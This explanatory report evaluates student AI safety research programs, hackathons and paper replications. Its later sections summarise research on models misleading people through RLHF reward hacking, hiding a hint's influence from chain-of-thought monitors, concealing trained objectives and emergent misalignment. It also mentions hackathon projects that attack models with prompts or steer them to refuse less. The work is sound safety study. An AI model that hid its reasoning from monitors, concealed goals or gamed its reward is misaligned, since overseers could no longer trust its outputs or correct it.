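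MARS screens applicants centrally before mentors see them. Everyone submits a general application, and some also take a coding test or complete a written assignment. Those who pass apply to individual mentors, who make the final choice. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* warned that this second stage could take up to two hours per mentor. Central screening saves mentors from reading hundreds of weak applications, but it can also reject someone with an unusual background whom one of the mentors might have wanted.

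The Cambridge organizers described their summer 2025 round as closest to SPAR in format and applicants, except for its week in person. They offered mentors $30 an hour. A mentor who worked ten hours in the opening week and one hour in each of the next eleven would earn about $630, a token payment for an experienced researcher.

| | AI Safety Hub Labs (2023) | MARS (2025–26) | SPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
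| Length | 12 weeks | 2–3 months | 3 months |
| Hours a week | part-time or full-time | 8–15 or more | 5–20 |
| Selection | – | central screening, then mentors choose | mentors choose |
| Pay for participants | none | none, but help with the costs of the opening week | none |
| Pay for mentors | – | $30 an hour in summer 2025 | none |
| Time in person | – | one week | none |
| Who manages projects | AI Safety Hub | mentors and research managers | mentors |

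MARS, which Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs, is only partly a student program. The Cambridge Students' Union lists the hub as a group of students, researchers and professionals, and in 2025 the hub advertised for a program manager to help run MARS and its other courses.

### What a campus gains and loses

SPAR's main advantage is its choice of mentors. Students could pick from 137 projects in spring 2026, while Georgia Tech had six in summer 2025. But a campus group can support more projects with the expert time it has. In a comment on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the University of Chicago organizer said that experienced students manage the group's projects with overall success. Outside mentors are still usually necessary but need not give much time. Georgia Tech's managers ran short of time, so this method works only if a club has enough experienced organizers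 with free hours.

Meeting in person probably helps teams keep going, though the evidence is limited. Georgia Tech's organizers found online attendance a constant problem in their study groups. The Cambridge organizers say mentors and participants have broadly liked MARS's in-person opening week because it gives projects momentum, but they have not published a comparison with teams that started remotely. A campus group can meet in person all semester without paying for flights.

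Student organizers graduate, and their knowledge and contacts can leave with them. The founders of a University of British Columbia group knew they would soon graduate but still found it hard to identify successors, according to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. They recommend that every organizer write thorough documentation before the year ends, and Georgia Tech's organizers urge groups to keep how-to guides and contact lists. Recruiting first-year students helps because they can serve for several years, but graduate students are more prepared to do research, so a club that needs both has to divide its attention between them. SPAR does not have to find new organizers every time a class graduates, because Kairos, which runs it, has paid staff.

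A campus group can also arrange course credit, as Berkeley's did. Credit might have helped with Georgia Tech's unfinished projects, because the risk of losing a grade is a stronger reason to make time than a promise to a friend. The student managers were also too busy, and credit would have helped them only if they could earn it too.

A campus organizer who sees a team every week can notice early that its project is failing, but this helps little if nobody nearby knows enough to suggest a better approach. In SPAR, the mentor usually has that knowledge but may give the team only two hours a week. MARS comes closest to providing both regular oversight and expertise, since its teams meet a mentor and a research manager every week, but this requires paid staff, which most student clubs do not have.

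### Should AI safety groups copy career clubs?

Georgia Tech offers research to students who have finished a reading course. A former marketing organizer for Columbia University's effective altruism group proposed that AI safety clubs lead with technical work instead. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.) The Columbia group's posters had invited students to talk about AI, and they attracted applicants, but not talented machine learning students. The organizer argued that ambitious students want to build their careers and have little interest in discussing philosophy.

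The organizer's model was Machine Learning at Berkeley, a club of about 50 students who spend 15 hours a week on projects and courses. Neither members nor organizers are paid, and the club accepts only about 7 percent of applicants. Members get experience, strong colleagues and often a published paper. An AI safety club built this way could let many people try research and then invest in those who do well, which would be more reliable than guessing beforehand who will. The organizer acknowledged that discussion might remain central for people who want to do conceptual research. A group at the University of Southern California was already trying a course that combined teaching about AI risks with technical projects, and had attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in its first semester.

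An Oxford organizer replied that Labs already worked much like this and had been great for students further along. The Columbia organizer wanted to go further and start with projects, doubting that discussion groups attracted talent well. Another commenter said Oxford required the introductory course first because many machine learning students want research experience of any kind. Early projects would make it harder to tell who cares about safety, and the group might end up training people for work that makes AI more capable.

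The Columbia organizer conceded the point and suggested a training program that students would have to complete before joining a project. It would need technical content, such as reading papers and coding assignments, because calling the existing discussion course "research training" would be misleading. During the program, organizers could judge how much each student cared about the risks. For students who cared less, most of the persuasion might come from talking about the risks at social events and inviting researchers to dinner.

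Georgia Tech's experience gives some reason to doubt that technical content alone would be enough, since its study groups had a rigorous curriculum and lost nearly everyone. The Berkeley career club's success may owe more to selection and commitment than to its choice of activities. It rejects 93 percent of applicants at a leading university for computer science, so its members would probably be impressive whatever activities it ran. It also expects 15 hours a week from each member, while Georgia Tech's organizers complained that joining a project was too easy and that nobody had time.

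Students may not need to finish training before starting a project. The Berkeley organizers had newcomers take a course alongside their projects, and wrote in SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* that they believed the combination had made their members much stronger technically. They did not test this, and their mentors had mostly picked people with machine learning experience. But the arrangement lets ambitious students work on a project from the first week and still gives organizers a semester of discussions to learn who cares about safety.

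## What do campus hackathons produce?

Campus hackathons mostly produce short reports on small first experiments by people new to AI safety research. A few reports become papers after months of further work. A hackathon also lets a student group lead with technical work, as the Columbia organizer wanted, because people can try research before taking any course.

### How does the weekend run?

Some student groups design their own hackathon, and others host a local site for an event that Apart Research runs in many cities at once. For a Berkeley site from January 30 to February 1, 2026, Apart Research chose the theme of enforcing international rules on AI and scheduled online talks for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday morning, before the work began. The site was open from 5 to 10 p.m. on Friday and from 10 a.m. to 8 p.m. on Saturday and Sunday. Those 25 hours, which included meals and a Friday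 evening talk, are less than half the minimum time for a SPAR project.

Talks held early leave more time for the projects. The planning guide *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020) warns that gatherings during the event take time from the work and can make the results worse. Participants at Georgia Tech complained of the same problem.

Esben Kran of Apart has found that matching people who arrive alone by their ideas works much better than matching them by background. The best method he knows is to have participants brainstorm before the weekend, share their ideas online and form teams around them. For its early interpretability hackathons, Apart provided starter materials that included code and videos, some of them made with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Kran said teams rarely hand in the starter code as their own project, because it lets them attempt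 something more ambitious.

The teams then refine a question, run experiments and write up the results. Many settle on an idea so late that a one-day event would seldom be long enough, as Kran warned. At the Global South AI Safety Hackathon, which Apart and regional groups held in June 2026, each team had 48 hours to produce a report of four to eight pages.

Judges score the reports against criteria published in advance. For a hackathon on the security of AI agents, Apart asked whether the project advanced the topic, whether it would make the world safer if someone completed it, and whether the team had done it well and shared its code. Two of these criteria reward a promising idea, so a team can score well with little data. A prize is therefore better evidence that a project is worth continuing than that its findings are correct.

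The Berkeley event offered $2,000 in prizes across five tracks. Winners could also get a faster route to job interviews at Lucid Computing, which co-hosted the event, or to research fellowships at Apart and another nonprofit. For someone looking for work, these opportunities may have been worth more than the prize money.

After the weekend, Apart invites some teams to apply to its Studio, a four-to-six-week program. According to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, invited teams have about two weeks to turn their report into a polished blog post. They have to compare their work with the most similar earlier research, and they can add more samples or an uncertainty analysis. Apart warns them against also improving the method, because they would probably take on too much. Teams can stop after publishing the post. Those who continue write a research proposal, as Apart Research's *Understanding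 Apart Lab Studio* explains, and the most promising move on to a four-to-six-month fellowship.

### What happened at Georgia Tech?

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative added an AI safety track to AI ATL, a large student hackathon that another organization, Startup Exchange, already ran. According to Hypepotamus' *Georgia Tech Hackathon Showcases What's Next In The World Of AI* (2023), the 2023 event drew students from 30 universities, who spent 48 hours building AI platforms to show to judges. Joining the hackathon gave the AI safety group an audience of students, most of whom had not come for AI safety.

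Yixiong Hao, the group's co-director, reported that about 350 people took part in the hackathon and submitted 104 projects. Sixteen teams, with about 50 members in total, entered the safety track. The organizers considered only six of the track's projects solid and relevant. They estimated that about 100 people had at least read the track's description or attended a workshop, and that 20 had engaged with the subject more seriously. If those six teams were of average size, their members would make up nearly all of the 20.

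The track was about evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. The page shown to participants, *AI alignment Evaluating LLMs* by the AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech, called evaluations one of the most tractable techniques in alignment research. The initiative chose about 30 minutes of background reading and arranged a workshop by Apart and talks by METR and the Center for AI Safety. About 30 people attended each.

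The organizers' top-ranked project, the Privacy-Resilience and Adaptability Benchmark, placed a model in a realistic setting involving sensitive information and tested it against several kinds of prompting attack. AgentArena had AI agents play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. DiALignment altered a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse requests, then measured how often it still refused. Most of the people behind these projects were new to AI safety, but they worked on versions of questions that professional researchers study.

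The other ten entries were poor mainly because of the hackathon's rules. Teams could submit one project to as many tracks as they liked, so they lost nothing by entering an irrelevant project in the safety track. Designing a project for that track meant being ineligible for most of the others, which rewarded the best use of some product. Participants also preferred tools they already knew and thought they would have no advantage in an unfamiliar subject.

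Organizing the track inside someone else's event was also frustrating. The organizers felt that their hosts never really tried to understand the track and found them a chore to deal with, though Hao thought both sides were probably at fault. He advised other groups to make sure the hosts are enthusiastic before agreeing to collaborate. He did not say how much the track cost.

Yixiong Hao thought a bigger presence at the venue could have doubled the number of solid projects. Mentors were available in person and online, but the group had no table at check-in, when everyone was there, and its speakers appeared online, on a screen. Next time the organizers would pitch the track at check-in, invite speakers in person and email participants before the weekend if they could get the addresses. They would finish persuading people by the end of the first day, when most teams have chosen a project.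 They would also give clearer instructions, with example projects and starter code, and keep the text short because participants did not like reading. Hao thought a well-known corporate sponsor and a well-known judge would be the biggest attraction but also the hardest to arrange.

A separate AI safety hackathon would avoid competition from other tracks, but it would mostly attract people who already had some interest. The best choice depends on whether a group wants good projects or new people. The Georgia Tech group's *GT AISI Policy Hackathon* (2025) advertised a standalone event on AI governance with three tracks: international cooperation, regulating how people use AI, and the privacy and copyright of training data. Hao had recommended no more than three tracks for a standalone event.

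### What does Apart supply to local sites?

Apart provides the topic, judging panel and prize money for research hackathons hosted by student and city groups. The local group provides a room, food and participants. Sites have included Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge and Oxford, along with cities in India, Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya. At some recent events, each team also received $400 of free computing. Local groups can help shape the topic. Before the 2026 Global South event, organizers from several Latin American sites agreed on shared tracks in AI security, technical safety, responsible AI and governance.

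But the sites share Apart's financial problems. Apart Research said in 2025 that its general funding depended mostly on three grantmakers. It had appealed to the public for donations after one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, ran short of money and turned it down. By November 2025 it was operating at capacity with about four full-time staff. It estimated then that $12,500 would pay for another hackathon for more than 300 people, or about $42 each.

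Apart Research said that most of its participants are graduate students or people further on in their careers, and that roughly 30 to 40 percent are mid-career technical professionals. Its results are therefore a poor guide to what undergraduates in a campus club would produce.

| Date of count | Events | Participants | Reports | Peer-reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the start of 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | – |
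| November 2025 | 45 | more than 5,000 | 485 | 22 |
| Early 2026 | 55 | more than 6,000 | – | 22 |

The figures in the last two rows probably cover different things. Apart Research said it held five hackathons between June and November 2025, so it is unlikely to have held ten more by the end of January. The later figure may include events other than hackathons.

Apart's count of participants also seems to include many people who never submitted anything. At a 2024 Apart hackathon on AI and democracy, 153 people signed up, about 60 submitted work, and the judges received 23 reports. If teams had about three members each, the 485 reports would have around 1,500 authors, less than a third of the participants Apart counted. People who drop out may still learn something, but they should not be counted as having completed a research project.

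The share of hackathon reports that became papers could be higher or lower than the 4.5 percent obtained by dividing 22 papers by 485 reports. Apart Research credits the 22 papers to its 105 fellows, who had months of additional time and support. A fellow's paper may have little to do with the report that earned them a place in the program, and a team that published without joining the fellowship might be missing from the count. Recent reports have also had little time to go through the months of research and peer review needed to become papers.

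Measuring a publication rate requires tracking every report from an event. Apart Research came close to doing this for a hackathon on the risks of many AI systems interacting. The hackathon's 21 reports led to two workshop papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, or about 10 percent. Apart chose this event to show donors what its hackathons could achieve, so the average rate across its hackathons is probably lower. Workshop papers are also generally easier to get accepted than main conference papers.

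Some useful hackathon results don't become papers of their own. The same hackathon contributed to a report on multi-agent risks by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which had partnered with Apart on the event. Apart also says it helped METR obtain hundreds of tasks for testing AI models. Writing such tasks may suit hackathons better than original research does, because a team can write a good one in a weekend without making a discovery.

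### What did the Bogotá and Mexican sites achieve?

The Global South hackathon had 17 in-person sites, and organizers in Colombia and Mexico have published detailed accounts. Not all the sites were campus events. The Bogotá organizer, a political scientist with a full-time job, rented a large house where participants from other cities also slept. AI Safety México ran its sites in Mérida and Guadalajara in venues that university and government partners provided for free. Most of its participants came from two partner universities, so its sites are the closer comparison for a student group.

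| | Bogotá | Mérida and Guadalajara |
|---|---|---|
| Applied or registered | 179 | 106 |
| Attended | 33 | 65, including 3 online |
| Reports submitted | 11 | 19 |
| Local cost | about $3,430 | about $2,300 |
| Cost per person | $104 | $35 |
| Cost per report | about $310 | about $120 |
| Reports in the top 20% of all 216 | 6 | 1 |

In Bogotá, 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day submitted a report. The final day was also a national election day, but 24 people were still working, and 12 stayed until 5 a.m. to finish. Food was the largest expense, at almost $1,600 for seven meals and snacks. Apart paid about $3,030 of the total, as well as the central costs of judging and prizes.

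The Mexico event could cost less because so many people worked for free. Six organizers spent about three months preparing, and the event had 12 speakers, 12 judges, 6 mentors and 6 volunteers. That makes 42 roles for 65 participants, although some people filled more than one. In Bogotá, one person did most of the work in six weeks, also without pay, and concluded that the main limit on running more events was organizers' time. A student group that budgets only for food and a room will probably underestimate the labor a hackathon requires.

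If quality had been the same everywhere, Bogotá would have had about two reports in the top 20 percent, and Mexico about four. Bogotá had expert mentors available throughout the weekend. Its organizer thought no other site did, but AI Safety México also reported having speakers and judges on hand throughout. Bogotá may have attracted more experienced people. Of the 13 attendees who answered a survey before the event, two had already published AI safety work, while nine had at most taken a course or read about the subject. No participant in Mexico had research experience in AI safety. But Bogotá produced only 11 reports, so one or two unusually strong teams could account for much of the difference.

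Bogotá also won four of the 13 prizes and honorable mentions. Apart reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America, so the ranking of all 216 reports is a fairer comparison between sites. The results still show that a site with many newcomers can produce reports that judges rate highly, but not how much the newcomers contributed to the best ones.

In surveys, participants said they enjoyed the weekend, although satisfied people are probably more likely to respond. Only 16 of Bogotá's 33 attendees completed the longer survey. Some respondents especially liked working with people from different backgrounds. Apart Research reported that participants in its earlier hackathons gave an average score of 8.6 out of 10 for willingness to recommend the event, and that 80 percent thought it was at least twice as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. These are guesses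 made soon after an exciting weekend, so they are better evidence of enjoyment than of lasting benefit.

### Do projects continue after the weekend?

Most hackathon projects stop within days. *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) followed 592 projects from 73 in-person hackathons, most of them at universities. About 35 percent had at least one commit (a saved change to the project's code) after the event, but only 17 percent were active by the sixth day and 3.6 percent after five months. More than half of the teams had described concrete plans to continue.

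A larger study found much the same. *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (Wilson, 2021), a review of work by Lukas McIntosh and Caroline Hardin, reports that only 7 percent of 11,889 projects from American student hackathons had any activity six months later. About 77 percent of all commits came within the first week.

Nolte and colleagues also found that teams who had worked on their code beforehand had about twice the odds of continuing in the first week. Winning one of a small number of prizes was also associated with continuing. Projects lasted longer if the members had varied skills that suited the technology and wanted to reach more users. Projects with intense work in the first week were less likely to last.

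However, these features don't help much in predicting which projects will continue. The researchers tested their model of the first week on 99 projects and it was right about 76 of them, but it identified only five of the 25 that continued. Guessing that every project would stop would have been right for 74. An organizer would probably learn more by offering several teams a small next step, as Apart does with its blog posts, and seeing who takes it.

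Most AI safety hackathon projects probably stop after the event too, since they also rely on volunteers who return to classes or jobs on Monday. The exact percentages are less likely to apply, because most of these studies followed software, which needs continued work if people are to use it. A research report can be complete and useful without further coding, and a team that turns one into a paper may continue in a new repository. Halmans, Paganini and colleagues (2026) collected 100,356 hackathon projects for *HackRep* but classified only 449 as scientific. They list whether scientific work continues after a hackathon as an open question.

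A project can also continue without the people who started it. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) describes a study of five teams at a Microsoft hackathon. Two of the projects were due to continue without any of their original members, although one team leader was trying to stay involved. Checking only whether a research team kept working can therefore miss a project's influence, so evaluators would also need to check whether other researchers used the team's report.

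Alex Foote, a data scientist with a master's degree, continued his project from one of Apart's interpretability hackathons with Apart's support and became the lead author of a publication at ICLR 2023, another leading machine learning conference. This was probably a workshop paper, since Apart Research says its fellows' ICLR work that year was in the workshop track. The work grew into neuron2graph, a tool for studying what individual parts of a language model respond to. Apart's hackathons began in November 2022 and the conference took place the following May, so the project went from hackathon to conference in about six months at most.

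The Georgia Tech project "Are you sure about that?" is more typical. The team tried to compare how well people and language models could spot written reasoning that did not reflect how a model had reached its answer. Yixiong Hao ranked it fifth of the six solid projects and reported no further work on any of them. The question was good, but a convincing answer would need many examples of reasoning that the researchers already knew was misleading, and enough human volunteers to judge them. A team could sketch that experiment in a weekend, but doing it properly would take much longer.

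## What is gained when students replicate published papers?

Replicating a published paper mainly teaches students how to run experiments. It yields a research result less often, usually when students find an error or check whether the finding holds in a model the original researchers did not test.

### Rerunning, reimplementing and extending

Students who replicate a paper can rerun the authors' code, write their own code from the paper's description (a reimplementation), or test whether the finding holds on a new model or dataset (an extension).

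Rerunning a paper's code teaches students to install research software, manage computing and read other people's programs. This can be difficult even when the code and data are open. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports that Arvan, Pina and Parde reproduced the results of only two of the eight such language-processing papers they tried. When the numbers do match, students have confirmed only that the code produces them, since a bug will usually produce the same wrong answer again.

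Reimplementation teaches more, because students have to understand every step well enough to write it themselves. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff reported that he had reproduced 162 of the 255 machine learning papers he attempted, or 64 percent, without using the original code. In an online discussion, *Where are the AI safety replications*, a researcher who had reimplemented earlier interpretability work said this makes bugs and poor design choices much easier to notice. The researcher believed that many AI safety papers have important bugs that nobody finds, because reimplementing an experiment takes a long time and brings little reward.

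Extensions have the best chance of producing a research result, since nobody knows the answer in advance. Several people have extended the work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (Tennant, Timm and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in smaller, openly available models and with dangerous medical advice instead of code.

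*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, by Dhoot, extended a finding about the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Emmons and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models mostly left a hint's influence out of their reasoning when the hint was simple, but seldom did so when using the hint required computation. Dhoot found the same pattern in 11 models from six families. This is useful to anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning, because it suggests that the method works best on harder tasks. Yixiong Hao, the Georgia Tech organizer, was one of Dhoot's two supervisors.

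A replication can also give other researchers a tool. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a model that Anthropic had trained to conceal an objective. They released it so that others could test methods for uncovering such objectives. They were not a student team, but a student group with enough computing power could attempt something similar.

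### What do student groups use it for?

Student groups use replication mostly to train students. The MIT and Harvard groups hold a joint weekend retreat every semester. At past retreats, students have replicated papers and built transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch. MIT AI Alignment does not list which papers students replicated or what they found, though those details would matter more if the purpose were to check published work.

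The MIT group also helps run CAMBRIA, an in-person bootcamp held outside the semester. It uses the ARENA curriculum and aims to teach students who know Python and introductory linear algebra to replicate machine learning papers. CAMBRIA has experienced teaching assistants, and the MIT group also hires assistants when its members study ARENA. Georgia Tech's organizers thought their own ARENA study groups had lacked this kind of contact. Tennant and colleagues did their work on emergent misalignment as the final project of an ARENA course, so the curriculum can lead students to extend earlier research as well as complete exercises.

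SPAR likewise advises people applying for technical projects to complete the ARENA curriculum and do independent research, and calls paper replications "a solid start." A replication gives a mentor something to judge when an applicant has no research experience. It is less useful to policy applicants, whom SPAR advises to collect writing samples.

CS221M, a university interpretability course, asks students to replicate a key figure from a paper and explain the work clearly. According to CS221M's *Final project*, graders consider whether another student could understand the gist of the paper by following the code and explanation. Student groups could use the same test, because a student who doesn't understand a figure would find it harder to explain than to copy.

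### A replication that overturned a result

The MIT and Harvard groups have not published a full account of a workshop replication, so a better example comes from early-career researchers with an adviser. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines a 2025 ICLR paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. During training, a second model, called the reward model, usually rates the answers in place of people. The original paper reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at answering correctly.

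Fluri began working with the paper during a 2024 internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. His team wrote on ICLR Blogposts that they admired the paper and had intended to build on it. In one of the paper's tasks, a model received a long story and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The team reran the original code and saw the same pattern of reward hacking, in which the model's reward rises but its accuracy does not.

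Then they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The original researchers had released a version from before the RLHF stage, and it already chose B in 88.5 percent of cases. The team searched the code and found that it cut off each story after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the model GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it rated 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could score how persuasive an argument sounded but not whether it was correct.

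The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They gave the full story to both Llama and the reward model, and prompted Llama to reason before answering. With two possible answers, guessing would be right about half the time.

| Experiment | Accuracy before RLHF | Accuracy after RLHF | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | about 52% | about 50% | yes |
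| Rerun of the original code | – | slightly lower than before | yes |
| New setup with full stories | 49% | 72% | no |
| New setup with shortened stories | – | little better than guessing | no |

The new model became accurate only with the full story, which suggests that the missing text caused the original result. But reward hacking did not return when the team shortened the stories again, so the change of model or prompting must also have contributed. In its summary, the team attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but this comparison doesn't support so strong a claim.

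The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The team answered that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper did not mention the restriction. The team retrained models in only one of the paper's three settings and did not repeat its experiments with people. Each run took about three days on eight powerful processors, and the team could do only one at a time. They still think RLHF can lead models to mislead people, but doubt that the paper measured the size of the effect.

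If the team had stopped when their numbers matched the paper's, they would have reported a successful replication of a flawed experiment. They found the problem by looking at individual answers, which a beginner can learn to do in an afternoon. Finding the cause and testing it took far longer.

### Why are failed replications hard to interpret?

Chandna and colleagues could interpret their result because they had first reproduced the original. If a team never reproduces the original result, its failure is weaker evidence against that result the more often the team makes mistakes.

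Suppose that a proportion *w* of papers have a wrong main result, and that no team can reproduce a wrong result. A team also fails to reproduce sound papers with probability *f*. After a failed replication, the probability that the paper is wrong is:

*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)*f*)

A failed replication is weaker evidence against a paper when the team often fails to replicate sound papers. In a hypothetical field, 30 percent of papers are wrong and attempts to replicate them always fail. If an expert team also fails on 10 percent of sound papers, its failure means an 81 percent chance that the paper is wrong. If beginners fail on 60 percent of sound papers, their failure means only a 42 percent chance.

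*Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, an attempt to reproduce emergent misalignment, shows why a failed replication can be hard to interpret. The author trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code using QLoRA, which reduces the computing needed by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The model started answering in code instead of becoming malicious. The author suggested that emergent misalignment may depend on how much computing goes into the training, but the choice of model or an error in the setup could also explain the failure. Tennant and colleagues found the effect in small models, so a shortage of computing is not the obvious explanation.

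Different reasonable choices can also lead to different results. *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment in which AI agents analyzed the same astronomical data in 12 ways. Their estimates of a distance ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published value of about 2.70. The original paper had stated the correction needed to get that value, but the agents did not recognize its importance until they saw how much it changed the answer. A student new to a field could easily overlook the importance of such a correction too.

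A report of a failed replication is useful only if it convinces readers that the experiment would have worked had the original claim been true. The team should first reproduce a simpler number from the paper and list every way its setup differs from the original. Changing one thing at a time helps locate the cause of the failure, and repeating runs shows how much the result varies by chance. Readers also need the code, the raw outputs, any reply from the original authors and a list of the claims the team did not test. All this may take longer than the experiment, so a group that wants publishable replications should plan for it from the start.

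### Can AI agents do the work?

AI agents can now do much of the work of replicating a paper when the authors have released their code, but they are less reliable when they have to write the code themselves. In PaperBench, a 2025 test by OpenAI, agents had to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The best agent at the time scored 21 percent, while human experts scored 41 percent on a smaller set of the papers. Some later researchers used a cheaper version of the test. According to *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), that version grades the code without running it. A high score on it therefore does not mean that an agent reproduced any results.

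Agents have improved most at rerunning code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports that they have nearly reached the maximum score on CORE-Bench, which tests this skill. In the paper's small randomized experiment, people who worked with agents reproduced results about twice as fast as people who worked alone. The real gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without agents ran out of time.

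*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. When the original code, data and trained model were available, the best agent reproduced the chosen result for 41 percent of papers. The best rate fell to 27 percent when agents had to train the model and 15 percent when they had to write the code. The agents' most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. They reported success on 128 runs, but the grading system confirmed only 73 successes overall.

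These rates probably understate what agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. A more structured method may also help. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent turn each paper's claims into separate targets and record evidence for each one. Across 12 runs on four papers, it met all 158 targets, according to *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*. But repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets and differed in how closely they matched its numbers, so meeting every target does not guarantee a perfect replication.

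For a public challenge in summer 2026, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) told participants to choose a conference paper, point a coding agent at it and publish a log of the results. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reported that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge verified at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers and every claim in 266 of them, or 12 percent. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results.

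Some of the logs had little to do with the paper being replicated. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant tried to replicate a paper about detecting deception inside models during training. The experiment gave a different model five math problems, and it solved two. The participant labeled the tests "toy-scale" and claimed no verified results, but a mentor who saw only that an applicant had taken part would learn almost nothing from that.

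### Does a replication still show an applicant's skill?

Matching a paper's reported number is now weak evidence of an applicant's skill when the original code is public. Salunkhe and colleagues found that 77 percent of the NeurIPS papers they classified had released code, so applicants can easily find such papers. Reimplementing a paper without public code is better evidence, though this too will weaken as AI agents improve.

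Finding a bug may also take less skill than it used to. In a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the Chandna team's post, a reader said Anthropic's model Fable 5 had found the shortened inputs when asked to look for bugs in the original code. The reader already knew about the problem, and the model may have had that information too, so this was not a fair test. The model also listed other possible bugs, which the reader had not checked. Someone still had to work out which bugs were real and whether they changed the paper's conclusion.

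Agents remain weak at that kind of judgment. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of such tasks without help by October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, but still struggled to plan experiments and produce reliable results. Giving a person an agent doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams checking social science papers. They found that AI-assisted teams had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and detected fewer major errors.

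A mentor can still learn a lot from a replication by asking about the decisions behind it. An applicant who did the thinking should be able to explain why they trusted the code, what surprised them and what they would expect if one part of the experiment changed. SPAR already tells applicants that strong answers explain why a solution works. Mentors could ask for the same explanation in an interview, where an applicant cannot easily have an AI agent answer for them.

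## Do these programs produce useful research?

Some of the research is useful. One early SPAR project grew into a paper that other researchers were still using and disputing in 2026. But the programs advertise their successes without reporting what happened to every project, so outsiders can't tell how common such results are.

### What do the publication counts leave out?

SPAR tells applicants that "most projects lead to published papers or preprints" with mentees among the authors. It adds that the leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML have accepted SPAR research and that TIME has covered it. Researchers can post preprints without peer review, so the first claim would hold even if every project had produced only a preprint. Coverage in TIME shows that a journalist found the work interesting, but not that other researchers rely on it.

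To check the claim that most projects lead to a paper or preprint, an evaluator would need to know the outcome of every project in a round. An evaluator could start with the 43 projects that SPAR (2025) named for its spring 2025 Demo Day, three fewer than it had offered that round. At least 22 of the 43 would have to lead to a paper or preprint, but SPAR doesn't report how many did.

AI Safety Hub reported that four of the five teams in its 2023 program eventually got papers into workshops or conferences. At Georgia Tech, the organizers expected only two of the six projects they mentored themselves to produce something publishable. Both samples are tiny, but the difference is a reason not to apply one program's success rate to another.

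On its Demo Day page, SPAR also credited projects from that same spring round with acceptances at NeurIPS and ICML, although the round had begun only three months earlier and review for the main conferences takes months. The acceptances may have been for workshop papers, work that began before the round, or projects from earlier rounds. By the December event, SPAR was attributing its acceptances to "previous SPAR rounds."

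MIT AI Alignment counts 43 papers by its members and alumni. The group has more than 300 active members, including people from the Boston area who do not attend MIT, and gives them an office, free computing and research discussions. The count could include papers that members wrote for a professor's lab or that alumni wrote in later jobs, even if the group contributed nothing to them. The count is better evidence that the group attracts people who publish than that it helps them publish.

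Acceptance at a main conference is not strong evidence of quality either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if NeurIPS had run the process again. Reviewers can also miss basic faults. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) describes a report claiming that papers accepted by the conference contained more than 100 citations invented by AI.

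When decisions are this random, submitting a paper to more venues raises its chance of acceptance. If a weak paper has a 20 percent chance at each of three venues and the decisions are independent, its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. A program that submits its work widely can therefore report more acceptances without doing better research.

### What came of two SPAR projects?

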